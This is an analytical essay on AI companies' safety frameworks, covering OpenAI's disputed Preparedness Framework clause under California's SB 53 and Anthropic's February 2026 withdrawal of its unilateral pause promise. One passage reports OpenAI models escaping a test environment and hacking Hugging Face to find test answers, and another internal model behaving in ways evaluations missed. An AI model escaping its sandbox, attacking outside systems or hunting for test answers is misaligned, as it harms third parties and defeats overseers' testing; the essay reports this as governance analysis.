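The clause's meaning soon mattered beyond coding tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

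On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under California law. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document repeats the description of High cyber capability almost word for word but contains nothing equivalent to the disputed clause. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to reduce risks to acceptable levels but does not list the safeguards required at each capability level. OpenAI also does not repeat its promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development at the highest level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new document does add a section on losing control of a model and covers some internal uses.

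OpenAI had an ordinary reason to write a separate document. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the threshold in SB 53 is far lower, and OpenAI also had European rules to meet. Whatever the motive, a watchdog that wanted to make the same accusation about a later model would first have to show that the more specific promise was still legally binding. Nolan described the commitments as legally binding in February, but by July she was calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The May document should not affect the original accusation, because it did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

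The dispute resumed in July after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part along with a more capable unreleased one. Johnston said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now".

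The hack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. But it weakens the same defence for the newer models, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity and the models reportedly worked on their own for days. If they had long-range autonomy, the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's interpretation of its rules.

OpenAI also disclosed in July that another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. It said that tests meant for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour. This supports the earlier complaint about relying on substitutes for a proper test, though it too concerns a model other than GPT-5.3-Codex.

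OpenAI was still revising its rules in mid-August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had paused its largest planned training run of a certain kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework.

### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, although Jason Kwon had denied opposing it.

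The request followed a proposal OpenAI made in June for a federal framework that would build on state laws including SB 53, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that stricter rules could shield established companies from smaller competitors by raising everyone's costs, but that the rules' protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that young companies often could not absorb the cost of regulation.

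A legal duty to monitor models during development would address much of what was disputed in February, regardless of how a company had worded its own framework. It would not settle whether OpenAI had followed its framework as written.

### What legal force changes for a watchdog

Before SB 53, a group that thought a company had ignored its safety framework could publish a complaint and hope to embarrass the company. Now the complaint can also give the attorney general a reason to investigate. Mowshowitz thought the main advantage was that people easily understand an accusation of breaking the law. He doubted the penalties would affect companies much, since in OpenAI's position he would not have delayed the release even a day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars.

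Companies also have more reason to answer. OpenAI declined to comment when The Verge asked about The OpenAI Files, but it gave Nolan a specific defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can test that defence against the framework.

Johnston could give a company a poor grade for a vague framework, but to accuse it of a violation he needs a clause that applied at the time and conduct that broke it, so vague wording now helps the company. He took this into account in July, when Nolan asked whether the models that hacked Hugging Face had reached OpenAI's "critical" level. He thought they had, on a plain reading, but noted that the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the hack might not have been severe enough.

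The company still holds most of the evidence. The attorney general can investigate, but a watchdog depends on what companies publish and what employees will disclose. SB 53 helps watchdogs less than one might expect. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack because it excludes incidents during that kind of safety evaluation. Reports of the incidents it does cover go to a state office, not to the public. The Midas Project also complained in its newsletter that no independent body can resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model's release.

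This dependence gives companies an incentive to promise and disclose less. OpenAI could be accused because it had made a fairly specific commitment and then admitted that its monitoring fell short of the standard. Mowshowitz, who believed OpenAI had broken the law, worried that enforcing it would punish the company for good commitments and for honesty. A competitor with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have given Johnston much less basis for an accusation.

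Watchdogs can reduce this problem by criticising companies that weaken or blur their frameworks as readily as those that break them. They also need to save every version, with its dates and the company's statement of which document satisfies which law. In OpenAI's case, a watchdog that saved only the May framework would not have the clause that the February accusation depends on.

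## How Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause was recorded

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, three months before OpenAI published its second framework. The most discussed change was that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling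 outran its safety procedures.

Anthropic had promised to pause only if its safeguards were late, and only until they were ready. But it had promised to do so without waiting for other companies to agree, which is why critics call the commitment unilateral. The promise stayed in the policy through three revisions.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* repeats Anthropic's explanation to Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued more carefully that if one developer paused while others went on training and releasing models without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading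 on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage.

The argument has some force, since a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and faced almost no regulation. By 2026, Anthropic had more to lose by pausing and, perhaps, less hope that other companies or governments would follow.

In place of the pause, Anthropic relies more on disclosure. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, with rules for outside reviewers. It also has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The LessWrong critic summarised these as a commitment to safety when Anthropic is in the lead, and a plan to at least match competitors that have strong safety measures. The critic mainly complained that the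 new policy doesn't require Anthropic to do anything before it releases a model.

### Comparing the versions

Anyone could discover the change, because Anthropic publishes the current and earlier versions of the policy on one web page, with the date each took effect. It has revised the policy three more times since February, most recently on 26 May. For each of those revisions, and for version 2.2 from May 2025, the page links to a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. It lists no redline for version 3.0, the revision that mattered most. The reason may be innocent, because a redline of a completely rewritten document is hard to read, but readers have to compare that version with the previous one themselves.

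A compiler finds the promise in version 2.2 and looks for the same duty, in any wording, throughout version 3.0. Searching only for the word "pause" could produce a false alarm if the company had rephrased the duty, or false reassurance if the word survived in a weaker sentence. In version 3.0, the appendix on competitors replaces the general commitment with a conditional one. A compiler can accurately write that Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, but writing that it ruled out ever holding back would be an exaggeration.

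Comparing versions of the policy shows that the text changed and when the change took effect. It doesn't show why Anthropic made the change, so for that a compiler has to rely on the company's explanation or on people who were there. It also can't show whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. The comparison requires an accurate copy of the older text. Anthropic's archive is convenient, but Anthropic controls it, so a compiler should save a separate copy of each version. The Midas Project's tool for monitoring changes to companies' policies serves this purpose, and it is more important when a company edits a page without keeping the old version.

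### How others described the change

Writers with the same two documents described the revision quite differently. Anthropic (2026) introduced it as an update based on more than two years of experience. The Wall Street Journal's headline was blunter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (a separate essay from the LessWrong critique with the same main title), Mowshowitz thought the headline left a lot out but did not seem wrong. The Center for AI Safety covered the change at the time in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, and returned to it in November when it organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement against the company.

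| Who described it | Their words | How well the words fit the two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, opening its announcement | "reinforce what has worked well to date" | True of some parts, but leaves out the pause |
| The Wall Street Journal | "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments" | Accurate, though general |
| PC Gamer | The commitment "is now gone" | Accurate for the unilateral promise |
| Center for AI Safety, newsletter | "removal of a core safety commitment" | Accurate |
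| Signers of the November statement | "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | "Weakened" is accurate, "quietly" is not |

The word "quietly" is hard to defend for this change, because Anthropic announced the new version on its website and explained the decision to a news outlet, and the Center for AI Safety reported it to its subscribers. The signers may have had other edits in mind, but the organisers cited the February revision.

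The statement's organisers also knew that in June 2026 Anthropic had called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The center's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described this as a proposal for the industry to slow down collectively. A complete record would include both Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone and its later call for a way to pause together with others. The later position is a weaker commitment, because Anthropic can hold it forever without pausing, but it is different from having lost interest in a pause.

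Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, saw little loss in the withdrawn promise. She argued that Anthropic's safety policy had always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's systems. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as saying that the company was dropping its "veneer of safety". A list of Anthropic's failures based on her priorities would begin with the misuse of its Claude chatbot in fraud schemes and might not include the pause.

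### First place with a C+

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index lists the same withdrawal among many pieces of evidence. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. They still gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company, the C+ that Axios reported.

The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' answers to its survey. A panel of outside AI experts then grades each company in six areas, and the institute combines these into an overall grade. Unlike at AI Lab Watch, no single reviewer decides the result, and companies can regularly supply information. But a company that answers the survey fully can earn credit it would have missed by not responding.

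Combining the areas also limits how much one broken or withdrawn promise can lower a company's overall grade. If all six count equally, a fall from a B to a D in one area lowers the overall grade by a third of a point, about the difference between a C+ and a C. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its most important commitment and drop no further than the companies just behind it. Since the reviewers found that those companies had weakened their commitments too, the withdrawal may not have affected the ranking.

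The institute's money comes mainly from a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, was an important early donor. Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor whose fund also gave The Midas Project a grant, helped found the institute. These ties could bias the institute in different directions, and outside graders give some protection against all of them. Any bias would matter most when the institute chooses what to measure, which it does before the panel sees any evidence.

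The C+ is easy to misuse. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that independent experts rank it first for safety, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that the same experts found it had retreated. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In the first of its three sentences, the signers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while racing to achieve it first. The second concerns the company's use of "safety branding", its weakened pledges and its lobbying. In the third, they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject the company's attempt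 to gain power.

A reader who wants to check the record of promises has to look elsewhere, because the statement names no document, date or clause. The organisers were more specific in an announcement the same day. As Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported for The Next Web, they made three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
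- It weakened the Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Only the second charge is about a commitment Anthropic made and took back. The first is that the company acted against its own beliefs, and the third concerns political conduct. All three may be fair reasons to distrust a company, but only the second could count as a broken promise.

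The signers are an unusually varied group, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the leaders of groups that want to pause it. Loyalty to one school of thought is therefore unlikely to explain their agreement. Some have commercial interests, since Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, both work in the industry that Anthropic dominates.

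Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, put the total above 1,000 five days later. The names are more informative than the number, since anyone could sign by filling in a form and confirming an email address. But a Nobel Prize in economics gives its holder no special knowledge of whether a company kept its safety framework.

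The organisers were also unclear about their own role. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety wrote that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. In its newsletter the following week, it wrote that it had led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. The discrepancy is minor, but a group that objects to a company's branding should be clear about who started its own campaign.

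Investors did not appear to be put off. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

### What Anthropic answered

In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a company spokesperson replied in general terms to criticism from the AI safety community, without addressing the pause. The spokesperson said Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

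Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a much fuller answer in October, after Nathan Calvin of Encode published nine complaints about the company. One was about the new policy, which Calvin said abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reprinted and summarised Amodei's reply. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility, and argued that his strategy of raising standards across the industry works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. By that argument, falling behind during a long pause would reduce Anthropic's influence as well as hurt it commercially.

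He also answered with his own list of what Anthropic had done over the past year. He wrote that it had helped pass SB 53, argued for a stronger version than the one that became law, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that some items on Calvin's list were mistakes.

These facts are relevant, and a compilation that left them all out would be unfair, but they do not rebut the complaint about the pause. A company can make sacrifices for safety in several areas and still have withdrawn the commitment that people relied on in another. Anthropic also chose to do the things on the list at the time, whereas the earlier promise was meant to bind it in advance.

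Anthropic's defenders could reasonably object to the statement. It doesn't define "safe", so nobody can say what Anthropic would have to do to qualify, or whether any company developing advanced AI could. The organisers also singled out Anthropic for a race they acknowledged its rivals were running too, explaining that it alone presents itself as a safety company and profits from that reputation. That is a good reason to hold Anthropic to its own words, but a weaker one for a general verdict on its safety, where the institute's reviewers had just ranked it ahead of its competitors.

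### Withdrawal or breach?

Mowshowitz reported in February that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic maintained that it had revised a voluntary policy. The two sides disagree mostly about what the company had a right to change.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about what the policy's text allowed. GovAI counts regular updates among the company's original commitments. Anthropic could amend any part of the policy with its board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. From October 2024 the policy also contained a warning that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, so anyone who read it knew that the promise depended partly on what competitors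 did.

This right is broader than the one OpenAI reserved in 2019. Anthropic used its right openly, publishing a dated new version and its reasons for the change. A framework that nobody was allowed to correct would keep the guesses made in 2023.

The critics have a stronger argument about the purpose of the promise. A commitment to pause is useful only when competitors are close and the company would lose a lot by stopping, and Anthropic gave those circumstances as its reason for dropping it. The 2024 warning described a particular event, a competitor crossing a threshold without safeguards, while the explanation to Business Insider referred to competition in general. Updating a test or a security standard changes how a company carries out a promise like this one, but removing the pause took away the consequence of failing the test.

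According to GovAI, lawmakers also built on frameworks of this kind when they wrote SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Those who took the frameworks as proof that companies could bind themselves might have written stricter laws if they had known how easily a company could remove the central commitment.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement, proposed a further test. Posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argued that a company which builds a dangerous technology because it cannot stop others from doing so has a duty to do everything in its power to change that situation. By this test, Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause is acceptable only if it works as hard for a collective pause as it does to stay ahead. Its call in June counts in its favour, but a single proposal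 is not everything it could do.

The fairest entry in a record of commitments would be "withdrawn on 24 February 2026", with the old text, the new text and the stated reasons. To write "violated", a compiler would need evidence that Anthropic carried on after reaching the point where the old policy, then still in force, required a pause. Readers should not take "withdrawn" to mean that Anthropic did nothing wrong. The company gave up a demanding promise when keeping it became hard, which is useful to know when judging the next one. The Seoul pledge, which also includes a promise to stop in extreme cases, is a separate and harder test for Anthropic because it cannot rewrite that text alone.

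SB 53 would probably not settle the question. Anthropic called the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary when it released version 3.0. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the framework had no binding rules on using models internally. Amodei defended the framework by citing flexibility too.

### Has Anthropic faced the same scrutiny as OpenAI?

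Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework is a good place to look for a double standard. OpenAI separated its legal duties from its more ambitious promises in May 2026, after The Midas Project's accusation. If Calvin is right, Anthropic had already done the same without facing such an accusation.

There are other signs that watchdogs went easier on Anthropic. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project put their largest effort into OpenAI, and no organisation has compiled a comparable archive of sourced documents on Anthropic. Anthropic had put concealed non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and dropped them after the uproar over OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI's terms were harsher, but the companies' conduct differed less than the attention they received.

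Much of the gap exists because OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's documents public, which gave compilers more to read. Nobody has yet forced Anthropic to release its documents in the same way.

Anthropic did receive scrutiny, though. Stein-Perlman questioned the power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz examined the February revision in detail within days or weeks of its release and has criticised Anthropic repeatedly since. Anthropic publishes risk reports under the new policy, and METR questioned the method of one but agreed that the risk was low. Outsiders have rarely been able to examine a competitor's reasoning that closely.

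By autumn the criticism had become much harsher. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety and spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day of the share offering. Steven Adler, who had found OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex unconvincing, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project signed the November statement, along with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. After this, it is hard to argue that the main watchdogs are protecting Anthropic.

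Johnston's criticism of Anthropic was harsh, but he did not examine the company as closely as he examined OpenAI. His year of work on OpenAI produced dates, quotations and links that a hostile reader could check, while the three sentences he signed about Anthropic provided none. Evidence for a fuller record is now easier to find because Anthropic has filed a prospectus with American securities regulators. The prospectus describes the company's business and risks to investors, and a listed company can face legal claims if such statements are misleading. A compiler could start by comparing the safety claims in that filing with all eight versions of the policy.
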